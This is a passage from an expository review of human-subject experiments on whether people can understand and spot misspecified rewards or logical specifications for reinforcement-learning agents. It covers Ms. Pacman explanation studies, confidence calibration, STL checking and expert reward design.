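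Reward bars, saliency maps, alternative pictures and sentences are local explanations, each of which explains a particular decision. A policy summary is a global explanation, which is meant to represent the agent's behaviour as a whole. Someone has to choose which decisions to explain locally, and in the 2021 Pacman experiment by Huber and colleagues, this choice had a larger effect than the saliency maps. Septon and colleagues found no clear effect of the choice once people had reward bars, perhaps because a few sets of bars were enough to show the agent's main priorities.

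If the reward ignores a feature such as laptops, the choice between HIGHLIGHTS and random moments would matter even with bars, because HIGHLIGHTS doesn't favor moments with a laptop. Random moments would include laptops about as often as the robot passes them, so they might be better for finding this kind of error, although they were no better than HIGHLIGHTS in any of these experiments.

Reward bars clearly helped people name an agent's priorities, but their effect on predicting its next action was mixed. This fits Sanneman's finding that knowing a reward's features and predicting behaviour are partly separate abilities. Naming priorities is probably more useful for finding a misspecified reward, because people can compare those priorities with what they want. The highway experiment didn't ask participants to make that comparison. They earned a 10-cent bonus for correctly saying that the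 Fast and Furious agent put speed first, whether or not they would want a car to drive that way.

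## Do people know when they have misread an agent's goal?

Suppose the coffee robot's owner studies a display and wrongly concludes that the robot avoids laptops. An owner who feels unsure may look again or watch the robot for longer, but one who feels certain has no reason to. So it matters whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy.

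The most direct evidence comes from the 2025 experiment by Towers and colleagues, in which people chose an agent's reward from a list of four and rated their confidence in each choice. The experiment tested comprehension, and participants didn't have to judge whether a reward was wrong. But one of the four rewards was perverse enough to give a rough idea of how well people might detect a misspecified one.

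### Sixteen questions about four agents

The researchers trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, each with its own reward. In the game, ghosts chase the player through a maze full of dots. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can eat them while they are blue.

| Goal | Reward | How often the reward comes |
|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot | Every two or three steps |
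| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill or blue ghost | Every 20 to 30 steps |
| Survive | +0.5 for each step alive | Every step |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each step alive | Every step |

Each of the 100 participants saw four types of explanation in random order and answered four questions about each, for a total of 1,600 answers. Each question showed a moment from the game and an explanation of what one of the agents would do there. The four types were a video of the agent in a similar situation during its training, a chart and a sentence summarizing the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps, a sentence describing the agent's next action, and a saliency map.

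People identified the agent's goal correctly 53.0% of the time with the video, 34.9% with the reward summary, 28.7% with the next action and 22.5% with the saliency map, where guessing would give 25%. Even with the video, only 11 of the 100 people identified all four agents' goals correctly. The test suits the video and the reward summary, because a goal is about the long run and both were designed to explain an agent's future. Towers had also developed both.

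*Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiment, reports participants' answers for each goal. The table shows how many were correct out of about 100.

| Explanation | Eat dots | Pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-situation video | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 |
| Reward summary | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 |
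| Next action | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 |
| Saliency map | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 |

The video worked for all four goals, though people mistook the dot-eating agent for the one whose goal was to eat pills and ghosts slightly more often than they identified it correctly (46 times versus 41). An agent that clears the maze of dots will eventually eat an energy pill too, and a short clip may not show which was its goal.

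The reward summary ranked second only because people did well on one goal, "lose a life". That was the only reward with negative numbers, so people could identify it by the minus sign. For the other three agents, people were right about 30% of the time, while ruling out "lose a life" and guessing among the rest would have averaged 33%. The summary contained the information needed to tell these three apart, since a reward at every step looks different from one every 20 steps. But people mistook the surviving agent for a dot-eater 42 times and recognised it only 27 times.

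The next-action description seems to have worked for "survive", but people also chose that answer for about a third of the other agents. With the saliency map, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that, for a given goal, the neural network relied on different parts of the screen than people expected.

Participants may have made some of these mistakes because the agents acted imperfectly. The researchers noticed that the agents occasionally made moves that served their goals poorly, and a participant who saw an agent miss an easy dot could reasonably conclude that it wasn't trying to get dots.

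### Would people recognise a perverse reward?

The "lose a life" reward is the "survive" reward with its sign reversed. A programmer could create it by misplacing one minus sign, which makes it the closest thing in the experiment to a misspecified reward. The researchers included it to see whether people could spot behaviour that makes no sense to a human player.

People recognised this agent in 138 of 402 answers, about a third. In the rest, they thought it had a sensible goal. With the saliency map, the most common answer was that it wanted to eat dots. With the video, 28 people thought it was after energy pills and ghosts, and 21 thought it was trying to survive. These mistakes are understandable, since the agent heads for ghosts, which can look like hunting them. It also avoids blue ghosts because they can't kill it, and this can look like caution.

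The number of correct answers doesn't show whether people could tell this agent from the others, because they may have favoured the answer "lose a life" whichever agent they saw. If that answer counts as an alarm, the false-alarm rate is how often people gave it for the other agents, and d′ measures how well they told the two kinds of agent apart, with 0 meaning they couldn't. Both figures are calculated from the counts in the thesis.

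| Explanation | "Lose a life" agent recognised | Other agents mistaken for it | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward summary | 51 of 101 (50%) | 24 of 299 (8%) | 1.4 |
| Similar-situation video | 45 of 101 (45%) | 30 of 299 (10%) | 1.1 |
| Next action | 26 of 100 (26%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 0.2 |
| Saliency map | 16 of 100 (16%) | 59 of 300 (20%) | −0.1 |

The video and the reward summary helped people tell a perverse agent from a sensible one, but the other two displays hardly helped. People probably did better here than they would with a robot at home, where they would have no list of answers to suggest what might be wrong. The minus sign wouldn't help with the coffee robot either, because its expected rewards are all negative whether or not it penalises passing laptops.

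### Most confident answers were wrong

After each answer, people rated their confidence on a five-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". They were confident or very confident in 859 of the 1,600 answers, and about 38% of those 859 were right. The next table shows how accuracy varied with confidence, with the number of answers in brackets. It combines the two lowest ratings because people seldom chose "very unconfident".

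| Explanation | Unconfident or very unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-situation video | 37.8% (37) | 48.9% (92) | 55.9% (213) | 60.3% (58) |
| Reward summary | 35.2% (88) | 32.6% (132) | 36.9% (149) | 35.5% (31) |
| Next action | 33.3% (51) | 28.7% (129) | 29.7% (172) | 20.8% (48) |
| Saliency map | 17.5% (97) | 25.2% (115) | 23.8% (143) | 24.4% (45) |
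| All four | 28.9% (273) | 32.9% (468) | 38.3% (677) | 36.8% (182) |

The bottom row slightly overstates how well people judged their own understanding. Accuracy rises with confidence in that row mainly because people were both more confident and more accurate with the video. With the other three displays, people were right 27.5% of the time when unconfident, 29.0% when neutral and 29.3% when confident or very confident, so their confidence was practically worthless as a guide to whether they had understood the agent.

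When people watched the video, their confidence was somewhat related to their accuracy. Counting only the confident answers would raise accuracy from 53% to 57% with the video, but only from 28.8% to 29.3% with the other three displays. Even so, people who were very confident after watching the video were wrong 40% of the time.

For the next-action description, participants' confidence seems not to have indicated whether their answers were right. Towers and colleagues report that accuracy fell as confidence rose, but the evidence for this is thin. Accuracy was between 28% and 30% for "unconfident", "neutral" and "confident" answers, so the decline depends on the two ends of the scale. At the most confident end, 10 of 48 answers were right, which is within the range expected from guessing. At the least confident end, 5 of 9 were right.

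The scale also makes overconfidence hard to measure precisely. A participant who chose "confident" might have meant 90% sure or 55% sure. 38% is too low in either case, but someone who meant "more confident than if I were guessing" would be less overconfident than the label suggests. Asking participants for a percentage would have shown how sure they were.

### Why did the ratings not track accuracy?

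After answering the four questions on each display, people rated how easy it was to identify the agent's goal and how well the display helped them understand it. The averages below are out of 5.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-situation video | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |
| Reward summary | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |

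People felt they understood the agent's goal nearly as well from the next action as from the video, although they were correct about half as often with the next action. They rated the reward summary lowest, although it came second for accuracy. Someone choosing a display by its ratings would probably rank the next action well above the reward summary.

This is probably because people were rating how easy the display was to read. A sentence such as "the robot will turn left at the fork" is easy to understand, and reading it doesn't make it obvious that anything is missing. The coffee robot's owner could read it and feel well informed without learning whether the robot turned left because of a person, a laptop or a shorter route. Understanding the reward summary requires some idea of what an expected reward is. Towers and colleagues think this is why people found it difficult, but people at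 least knew that they were finding it difficult.

The researchers also found no correlation between these ratings and accuracy for individual participants. This is fairly weak evidence because each person answered only four questions per display, so one lucky guess changed their score by 25 percentage points. For the displays on which most people were close to guessing, the differences between scores were largely luck, and no rating could have matched them. The high average ratings are more worrying, because people who knew they were guessing should have rated the next action near the bottom of the scale.

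Towers and colleagues say that if they ran the survey again, they would ask more questions per display, improve the instructions, which confused several participants, and add attention checks. They removed people who failed both comprehension questions at the start, but had no checks for people who stopped reading later. People who click at random lower average accuracy and weaken the link between accuracy and confidence, so they can make a sample look worse calibrated than its careful members are.

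### Two earlier studies found a similar gap

Two studies from the Georgia Institute of Technology also compared people's opinions of explanations with how well they could use them. Neither was about rewards, so they can only show whether the gap between the two also appears outside Ms. Pacman.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022), 286 people answered multiple-choice questions about everyday situations with the help of a virtual agent. The agent suggested an answer to each question and was wrong on 5 of the 14 main questions. Seven groups each saw a different type of explanation for the suggestions, such as a decision tree, a table of probabilities or a sentence about what would have changed the answer. An eighth group saw none. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, including those that defended wrong answers.

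Participants then rated the explanations on 30 statements, such as "I understood the agent's reasoning." The ratings correlated at 0.56 with trust in the agent but at only 0.15 with the number of questions answered correctly, so they accounted for about 2% of the variation in accuracy. People rated some types of explanation much higher than others, but no group was significantly more accurate than any other, including the group that got no explanation. The correlation can't establish Silva and colleagues' conclusion that explainability improves performance, and the comparison between groups doesn't support it.

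Participants in this study saw the correct answer and their running score after every question, while the published design of the Ms. Pacman survey includes no step that told people whether they were right. Lack of feedback therefore can't be the only reason that ratings track accuracy so poorly.

People also rated whether they understood the reasoning behind each suggestion and whether they agreed with it. The two ratings correlated at 0.79, while understanding correlated with accuracy at only 0.13. The suggestions people said they understood were usually ones they agreed with. If this also holds for rewards, an owner might feel sure they understand the coffee robot because they imagine it shares their priorities. The researchers advise caution because each result rests on a single question.

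The second study, *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024), tested how well 231 people could predict the moves of a simulated self-driving car on a highway. The car's rules were the same for everyone, but different people saw them as a decision tree, a paragraph, a simplified and better laid-out text, or a short program. Participants watched four clips and predicted the car's next moves, first without the rules and then with them. Each time, they also rated their confidence from 0.2 ("not confident at all") to 1 ("extremely confident").

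The researchers combined confidence and correctness in one score:

score = Σ c_after δ_after − Σ c_before δ_before

Here c is a person's confidence in an answer, δ is +1 if the answer was right and −1 if it was wrong, and each sum covers the four clips. Someone who moves from a wrong answer with confidence 0.6 to a right one with confidence 0.8 gains 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. Someone who is wrong both times but whose confidence rises from 0.4 to 1 loses 0.6. Unlike plain accuracy, this score penalises an explanation that makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

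By this measure, people scored about 2.5 points higher with the tree than with the simplified text (p < 0.001), and they got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right. But people rated the simplified text as significantly more useful. The tree's advantage in the combined score was smaller for people with little background in computer science, who may be the most likely to own a household robot.

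Ratings also depended on an irrelevant difference in what participants had seen. Before predicting the car's behaviour, half of them watched it crash and half watched it reach a finish line, although the same rules controlled it in both cases. Those who saw the crash had a significantly worse attitude to working with the car, but their predictions were no worse.

A decision tree may make an agent's reasoning easy to follow without making its mistakes easier to see. In the 2024 study, the tree was the best display for prediction. In the 2022 study, people who saw trees agreed with the agent's wrong suggestions more than people who saw a list of important features or a sentence naming the main one, though they didn't accept more wrong answers. The later Ms. Pacman results don't concern trees, but like both earlier studies, they show that people's opinions are a poor substitute for a test.

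### Does the overconfidence come from the display, the task or the people?

The Ms. Pacman survey can't show whether the explanations caused people's false confidence, because everyone saw an explanation with every question. Suppose another group had seen only the game screen and the four goals. If they were confident in half of their answers and right in a quarter, the explanations would have caused little of the false confidence. If they were confident in only a tenth, the explanations would have caused most of it. Such a comparison is practical, since Huber and colleagues included a group without explanations in their own Pacman study.

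The same people were confident in 68% of their answers with the video, 55% with the next action, 47% with the saliency map and 45% with the reward summary, so the displays must have affected their confidence. People felt more confident with the next action than with the reward summary, but were less accurate. These data only compare the displays with one another, so all four might have raised confidence above its natural level, or none might have.

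Silva and colleagues asked participants to rate 30 statements on a seven-point scale, so totals could run from 30 to 210, with a midpoint of 120. A group that saw no explanations gave an average total of 158. That was higher than the 145 from people who saw tables of probabilities, and not far below the highest group average of 177. Much of what such questionnaires measure therefore seems to be goodwill that people would have shown without explanations.

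The task probably contributed too. Most people know roughly how to play Pacman, and a sensible goal will seem plausible for almost any move. With the next-action description, people chose "survive" or "eat dots" in nearly two thirds of their answers, although those were the right answers only half the time. Lee and colleagues' 2022 experiment used abstract shapes instead of familiar objects, and there people's confidence did fall on harder questions.

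There is less evidence that certain kinds of people misread goals more often. In the Ms. Pacman survey, age, education and knowledge of AI or the game did not usefully predict accuracy. People who were more confident on average were hardly more accurate, so a researcher could not have identified the best judges by asking how confident they were.

Tambwekar and Gombolay collected almost exactly the data needed to separate these causes: each person's confidence in the same predictions before and after the explanation. But they reported confidence only in combination with correctness, so we can't tell how much more certain people became about the predictions they still got wrong. For the Ms. Pacman video, a second control group could also watch random clips of the same agent. This would show whether choosing a similar situation helps or whether people just need to see the agent play.

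## Can people tell that an objective is wrong by inspecting it?

One agent in the Ms. Pacman survey was rewarded for losing lives, but nobody asked participants whether anything was wrong with it. The experiments closest to a real test of detection come from a neighbouring field, in which people check robot instructions written in logic instead of as a reward. The researchers mixed faulty instructions with sound ones and paid participants for correct judgements, but participants still missed many of the faults.

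### How a logical specification differs from a reward

Temporal logic is a notation for rules about what must happen over time. One version, signal temporal logic (STL), deals with measured quantities and time limits. A specification for the coffee robot might be:

G[0,9](distance from people > 1) ∧ F[0,9](at the table)

G means "at every step", F means "at some step" and ∧ means "and". So the robot must stay more than one space away from people for its first nine steps, and reach the table within those steps.

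A reward ranks trajectories and the robot takes the highest-ranked one, whereas a specification only sorts trajectories into permitted and forbidden, and the robot may take any permitted one. This specification permits both the 6-step route past the laptop and the 9-step detour, so it is wrong for a user who wants the laptop protected. But if that user imagines only the detour, they will see nothing wrong with the specification.

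A person can show that a specification is wrong by finding one permitted trajectory they would object to. Showing that a reward is wrong requires finding a room where they would object to the trajectory with the highest reward. Checking a reward takes more arithmetic, but the person only has to judge one trajectory per room instead of every trajectory a specification permits.

With both rewards and specifications, a single good example proves little, and the only fault may be something the designer left out. Experiments on specifications can therefore suggest how well people search for bad cases and notice omissions. They can't show whether people would notice that a laptop penalty of 2 should have been 5, because the specifications' rules have no weights.

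### People approved specifications that could lose the game

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check logical specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red agents. Most participants were volunteers from the general public, but the researchers also invited people from research groups in formal methods, the field that works with such specifications.

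Each person judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, meaning that every plan that satisfied them would win. Participants who thought a specification was invalid had to say whether no plan could satisfy it or whether some plan could satisfy it and still lose. They earned $0.67 for each correct answer, and the most accurate participant got another $25.

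People were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%, but someone who called every specification valid without reading it would have averaged 50%, slightly better than the participants did. The score slightly understates how well people detected faulty specifications, because those who rejected one for the wrong reason got no credit.

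Participants also leaned towards approval. They usually judged valid specifications correctly but misjudged most of those that could lose the game, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. The coffee robot's owner would make the same mistake if they imagined the detour, saw that the rules allow it, and approved the rules without looking further.

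The specifications came in three formats: a formula, an English translation laid out in indented lines, and a decision tree. People tended to prefer the English, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly between formats. They also didn't do significantly worse with longer or more deeply nested specifications, although even the longest had only 49 symbols. The main difficulty therefore seems to be working out what the rules allow, and people still have to do that after the symbols are translated. A plain-English reward explanation may have the same limitation.

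People who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and scores varied widely among the 13 people with the most familiarity. Those 13 were very confident, but no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice.

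Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from a study by Greenman and colleagues, in which people trained in temporal logic decided whether a single trajectory satisfied a formula. They were more accurate, though one group of students again had more trouble when the right answer was "no". The comparison is rough because participants in the Greenman study had more training and only two answers to choose from, but judging one example against a rule is probably easier than working out everything the rule permits.

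### Working through examples took longer and hardly helped

If people approve a specification too quickly, making them work through examples might slow them down. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested this with 55 people and a simpler game. An agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of its opponents, which stayed still. Participants judged, for each of ten specifications, whether the agent would always win. With two possible answers, guessing would give 50% accuracy.

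One group only read the specifications. Before answering, the other two groups had to draw trajectories that satisfied the specification, either three winning ones to approve it or a losing one to reject it. In one of these two groups, software blocked any trajectory that broke the specification.

| Group | Average correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing examples, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
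| Drawing examples, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than chance, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. With only 13 to 15 people in each group after exclusions, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points. But even 67% accuracy would be poor for a safety check. The groups also reported similar confidence.

The overall average of 65% may not be a real improvement on the earlier study's 45%, because people in the later study had one fewer answer to choose from and the analysis left out eight participants who had given up on the task. The later study didn't confirm the bias towards approval, since accuracy didn't depend significantly on whether a specification was valid. That bias was strong in the earlier study, but it may not occur in every task of this kind.

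The trajectories that people drew help explain why drawing them made so little difference. Without feedback, 34% of them broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate. People who drew trajectories that satisfied the specification were more likely to answer correctly when it was valid, but more likely to answer incorrectly when it was invalid. This is what one would expect if people understood the rules well enough to draw three winning plans, then approved the specification without noticing that it also allowed a losing one.

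One participant had a better method. They first imagined that the robot was trying to get caught, and checked whether it could reach the goal in time only if it had no way to get caught. Similarly, the coffee robot's owner could look for the worst thing the robot could do without losing points. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software find and display them.

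*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes software that doesn't require the user to work with formulas at all. The user labels example runs as acceptable or not and, when able, answers questions in ordinary language. Each label eliminates every candidate formula that disagrees with it, so the software can search through millions of formulas. This makes sense if people are better at judging single examples than rules, but a user who mislabels a run may eliminate the formula they wanted.

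### Experts wrote rewards that failed in some rooms

Practitioners often check a reward by watching what the robot learns from it. Researchers behind eight publications on self-driving cars told Knox and colleagues that they had all adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car learned to drive satisfactorily. In a later survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

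That survey appears in Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. The paper also reports an experiment with 30 people, mostly PhD students, who all had experience or in-depth training in reinforcement learning. Participants had an hour to train an agent to play a small game called Hungry Thirsty, and could choose the reward, the learning algorithm and its settings.

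The game takes place on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step there is a 10% chance that it becomes thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A correct reward would be 1 point for each step when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. Any of the available algorithms could learn from this reward, but 97% of the experts wrote a more complicated one.

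Booth and colleagues then calculated the best behaviour under each submitted reward and compared it with the behaviour the task called for.

| Where the food and water were | Rewards that worked |
|---|---|
| Adjacent corners | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| Opposite corners | 14 of 30 (47%) |

So 16 of the 30 experts (53%) submitted a reward that failed to express the task, even though it had only four numbers and they had chosen all of them. One of the rewards that worked only in the easier layout was:

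| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| Not hungry | 0.5 | 1.0 |

This looks sensible because the best state gets the most points and the worst gets the fewest, but the agent can earn about 0.5 points a step by standing at the water and drinking without ever eating. By a rough calculation, going back and forth between the food and the water earns about 0.6 points a step when they are 3 steps apart. When they are 9 steps apart, it earns only about 0.4, because the agent usually gets thirsty again before it reaches the food, so in the larger layout the agent stays at the water and goes hungry.

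Most of the experts (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each state was in isolation. Only about 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time. The designer of the reward above was one of them, and said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go".

The experts made these errors themselves, so the study had no planted faults, no set of sound rewards for comparison and no chance level for detection. Nobody asked the experts to look for mistakes, either. But they had reasons to care about the result, including a $10 bonus for the best agents, and each expert trained at least three agents before choosing a reward to submit.

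Some of the experts may never have seen their reward fail. The food and water moved at random each time an expert trained a new agent, and 4 of the 12 possible placements put them in opposite corners. An expert who trained four agents had about a 20% chance of never seeing that layout. Others may have seen an agent starve in that layout and blamed the algorithm, since an agent that hasn't finished learning can look much like one with a bad reward.

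The study also found evidence that people fitted their rewards too closely to their chosen algorithm or settings (overfitting). Booth and colleagues used three standard algorithms to retest every reward each person had tried. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layout, 15 (68%) had passed over another of their own rewards that did much better with at least one of the algorithms. In one case, the earlier reward led to a total score of about 138,000 during training, while the submitted one led to about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

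An overfitted reward is not always misspecified, because the behaviour that maximises it may be exactly what the designer wants, even if some algorithms fail to learn that behaviour. Someone who judges a reward only by watching a trained agent can't easily tell overfitting from misspecification.

Software could help by choosing the environments where people test a reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that did better than choosing environments at random or choosing those that looked hardest. In one example, a self-driving car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles, where a designer might not have thought to test. But the tests used a simulated designer, so they don't show whether a person would notice the fault in the chosen environment and know how to fix it.

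### Letting people reject a robot's explanation

Another approach is to have people approve or reject an explanation of the reward. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *REVEALE*, developed a procedure that combines this with learning the reward:

1. The software learns from demonstrations that a person has ranked. Several rewards usually fit them, and it starts with the most probable.
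2. The person picks a situation and asks for an explanation of the reward there.
3. The software displays the reward for that situation and how much each feature contributes to it.
4. The person accepts or rejects the explanation.
5. After a rejection, the software shows explanations from other possible rewards, and the person picks the one closest to what they want.
6. The software updates its estimate and repeats the process until the person has accepted every explanation.

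For example, a self-driving car might learn from a driver who always stops for people walking dogs. The demonstrations fit a reward for stopping for a person with a dog, but they also fit a reward for stopping for either a person or a dog, or for any object, including a plastic bag. If the driver asks about a person with a dog and sees that the dog contributes almost nothing to the reward, they can reject the explanation. They can catch the error this way without seeing the car meet a dog on its own. Watching the car meet a person with a dog would not reveal the error, because the car would stop for the person anyway.

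If the reward is linear, one of the explanations tested is simply the list of weights. A perfectly accurate person can then narrow down the possibilities quickly, because each choice between two random explanations halves the number of remaining rewards on average. To eliminate x% of them takes

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

choices, so seven choices are enough to eliminate 99%.

However, the type of explanation matters. As in the tank game, the saliency maps did not show whether a feature's influence was good or bad. In the dog example, cars trained with feedback on saliency maps averaged −13.5 points, worse than the −6.1 averaged by cars trained from demonstrations alone. Cars trained with feedback on the weights averaged −2.6, the best possible score.

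The paper reports no human participants. Its results are averages over 60 random seeds, and its method assumes that feedback on the explanations is accurate. The results show that accurate feedback can correct a reward, but not whether people can provide it.

A wrong approval also does harm in this procedure, because the software treats an accepted explanation as evidence about what the person wants. If the coffee robot's owner glanced at "step −1, laptop 0, person −10" and accepted it, the software would favour rewards that ignore laptops. An owner with the bias that Siu and colleagues found would therefore reinforce the robot's mistake.

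### Comparing a trajectory with an alternative

Wehner's thesis, *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), proposes showing people what the agent did and something it could have done instead, along with the reward for each. Suppose a car gets 4 points for driving straight and 2 for swerving. A viewer can guess that the reward discourages either swerving or getting close to the next lane, and more pairs of trajectories could show which.

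Unlike ordinary example trajectories, these pairs show directly how an alternative scores under the reward. For the coffee robot, an ideal pair would be two 6-step routes, only one of which passes the laptop. Both would score −6, so the viewer could see that passing the laptop does not lower the score.

Software might not pick that pair. Wehner generated pairs using six criteria from earlier research on such explanations, and found that one of them, validity, contributed especially strongly to how informative the pairs were. In that research, validity usually means that the alternative leads to a different outcome. If software selects pairs with different rewards, it will skip the two routes that both score −6, even though that pair would expose the error.

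These tests used a "proxy-human", a regression model that learned about the reward from the explanations. It learned a substantial amount, some of which carried over to different kinds of trajectories, but it didn't capture every aspect of the reward. The tests simulated comprehension, but they couldn't show whether a person would recognize a reward as wrong, because the model had no preferences to compare it with.

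### What simulated judges leave out

Testing explanations on a simulated judge is a reasonable first step. If a model that processes every explanation in full can't infer the reward, the explanations may not contain enough information. These tests also cost little, so researchers can try hundreds of variations before recruiting participants. But if the model succeeds, that shows only that the information is there, and people often miss information they are shown.

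People also get tired and frustrated. Eight participants in Hurley and colleagues' study gave up on a ten-question task, while Mahmud and colleagues' simulations used 64 choices between explanations for each linear reward and 256 for each nonlinear one.

Researchers could make a simulated judge more realistic by having it sometimes answer incorrectly. If the mistakes were random, asking more questions would mostly cancel them out. But a person who believes that any sensible robot avoids laptops will make the same mistake each time, so asking more questions won't help.

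Simulations usually also assume that the judge knows exactly what it wants, but people may be unsure or may say something other than what they mean. Muslimani and colleagues acknowledge that their metric, which compares a reward with a person's stated preferences, may be unreliable and could mislead the designer if those preferences don't reflect the person's true beliefs.

### Finding a fault that people know is there

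People did much better when they were told that something was wrong and asked to find the cause. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) showed 70 people videos of a simulated robot trying to make coffee. The recipes were fictional, with ingredients such as lava, so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. The researchers had trained each agent in a fixed layout. They then moved, blocked or removed an object, and the agent failed or became inefficient.

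All 70 participants saw four snapshots from each video. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a picture of how the world would have needed to look for the agent to take the right action. A "reverse world model" generated these pictures by working backwards from an action and its result to the situation that came before. Participants then chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. With 16 combinations, guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

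| What the researchers changed | Correct without pictures | Correct with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 3% | 27% |
| Moved an essential object | 33% | 86% |
| Blocked an essential object | 27% | 62% |
| Removed an essential object | 42% | 84% |
| All four | 27% | 65% |

The pictures made a significant difference in all four cases. People who saw them took no longer, reported a lower workload and trusted the system more. This is among the strongest effects of any explanation for agents. It came from a direct comparison of what the agent needed with what was there, which didn't require participants to interpret a chart or work out a policy.

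However, the researchers put the faults in the kitchen and didn't change the agents' rewards. Participants also knew that every case had a fault, so the experiment tested whether they could locate faults, and can't show whether the pictures would cause false alarms about a robot that was working properly. Even with the pictures, nearly three quarters of people failed to work out that the agent had been relying on an object it didn't need (first row of the table).

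None of these studies showed people a mixture of correct and deliberately faulty robot rewards and asked which were faulty. Siu and colleagues used the closest design, but with logical rules instead of rewards. Booth and colleagues studied rewards, but only ones that people had written themselves.

The pictures might still help with a faulty reward. If the coffee robot's owner asked why it hadn't taken the longer route, the software might show a person standing on the short route, since that would make the robot take the longer one. A careful owner might then wonder why the laptop already on the short route hadn't had the same effect. But the owner would ask about the longer route only if they had already noticed that the robot was going the wrong way.

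## Does telling people which feature is in doubt help them correct the reward?

If software names the feature in doubt, the coffee robot's owner only has to supply better input. Merker and colleagues tested this with people in two papers. The robot asked for new demonstrations in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (May 2026) and asked people to choose between trajectories in *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026).

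### How software can spot a neglected feature

The method assumes that people are consistent about what they pay attention to. Suppose the owner demonstrates five times how to carry the coffee, and the software records in centimetres how close the cup came to a person and to a laptop.

| Feature | Five demonstrations | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from person | 58, 60, 62, 59, 61 | 60 | 2.5 |
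| Distance from laptop | 10, 45, 25, 60, 35 | 35 | 362.5 |

The variance is the sum of the squared differences from the mean, divided by one less than the number of demonstrations. The owner kept the cup about 60 cm from the person every time, but its distance from the laptop varied widely, so the owner may not have been thinking about the laptop.

A variance means little by itself, because some features vary a lot even when people attend to them. Merker and colleagues therefore simulated demonstrators who attended to different combinations of features, and recorded how much each feature varied. With these records, the software can compare every possible set of neglected features by Bayes' rule:

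P(set | variances) ∝ P(set) × P(variance 1 | set) × P(variance 2 | set) × …

Suppose the person's variance of 2.5 is 10 times as likely if the owner was paying attention to the person as if they weren't, and the laptop's variance of 362.5 is 8 times as likely if the owner was ignoring the laptop as if they weren't. If all sets of ignored features start out equally probable, the relative weights are 80 for the laptop alone, 10 for nothing, 8 for both and 1 for the person alone. The probability that the owner was ignoring only the laptop is therefore 80/99, or about 81%, so the robot asks about the laptop.

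The robot has to ask because an owner who doesn't care about the laptop would produce the same numbers. The test can also miss a neglected feature. If the furniture happens to keep the cup 20 cm from the laptop in every demonstration, the variance will be small and the software may infer that the owner was being careful.

A language model first removes features that a typical person would consider unimportant for the task, so that the robot doesn't ask about forks and apples. The robot might therefore never ask about an owner's unusual concern, such as keeping coffee away from one bowl. The method also can't flag a feature that isn't on the robot's list.

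In simulations, asking about the flagged feature generally recovered the true reward faster than asking about random features. The exception was height above the table, because simulated people who ignored it often kept the cup low anyway, so there was little to correct.

### Twelve people taught a real robot arm

In the user study, 12 participants with moderate experience of operating robots guided a Franka arm by hand to show it how to carry a mug of coffee across a table. The researchers told them that the robot was "bad at this task" and gave them four objectives: keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from electronics and away from people. The researchers repeated these objectives before each condition.

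Each participant taught the robot in three conditions, in an order that varied between participants. In one, the robot asked for a demonstration without guidance. In another, it first acted out its learned reward, which is called a rollout. In the third, it named a feature, for example by saying "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop", and asked the person to focus on it.

After some practice, participants gave three demonstrations with distance from people as the neglected feature and three with distance from the laptop. The software learned a new reward from these and a fixed set of earlier demonstrations. The researchers then used the true reward to score the trajectories that the new reward ranked highest. They also asked participants which features they had emphasised, which gave 24 answers per condition.

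| | No guidance | Rollout | Sentence naming the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in true reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
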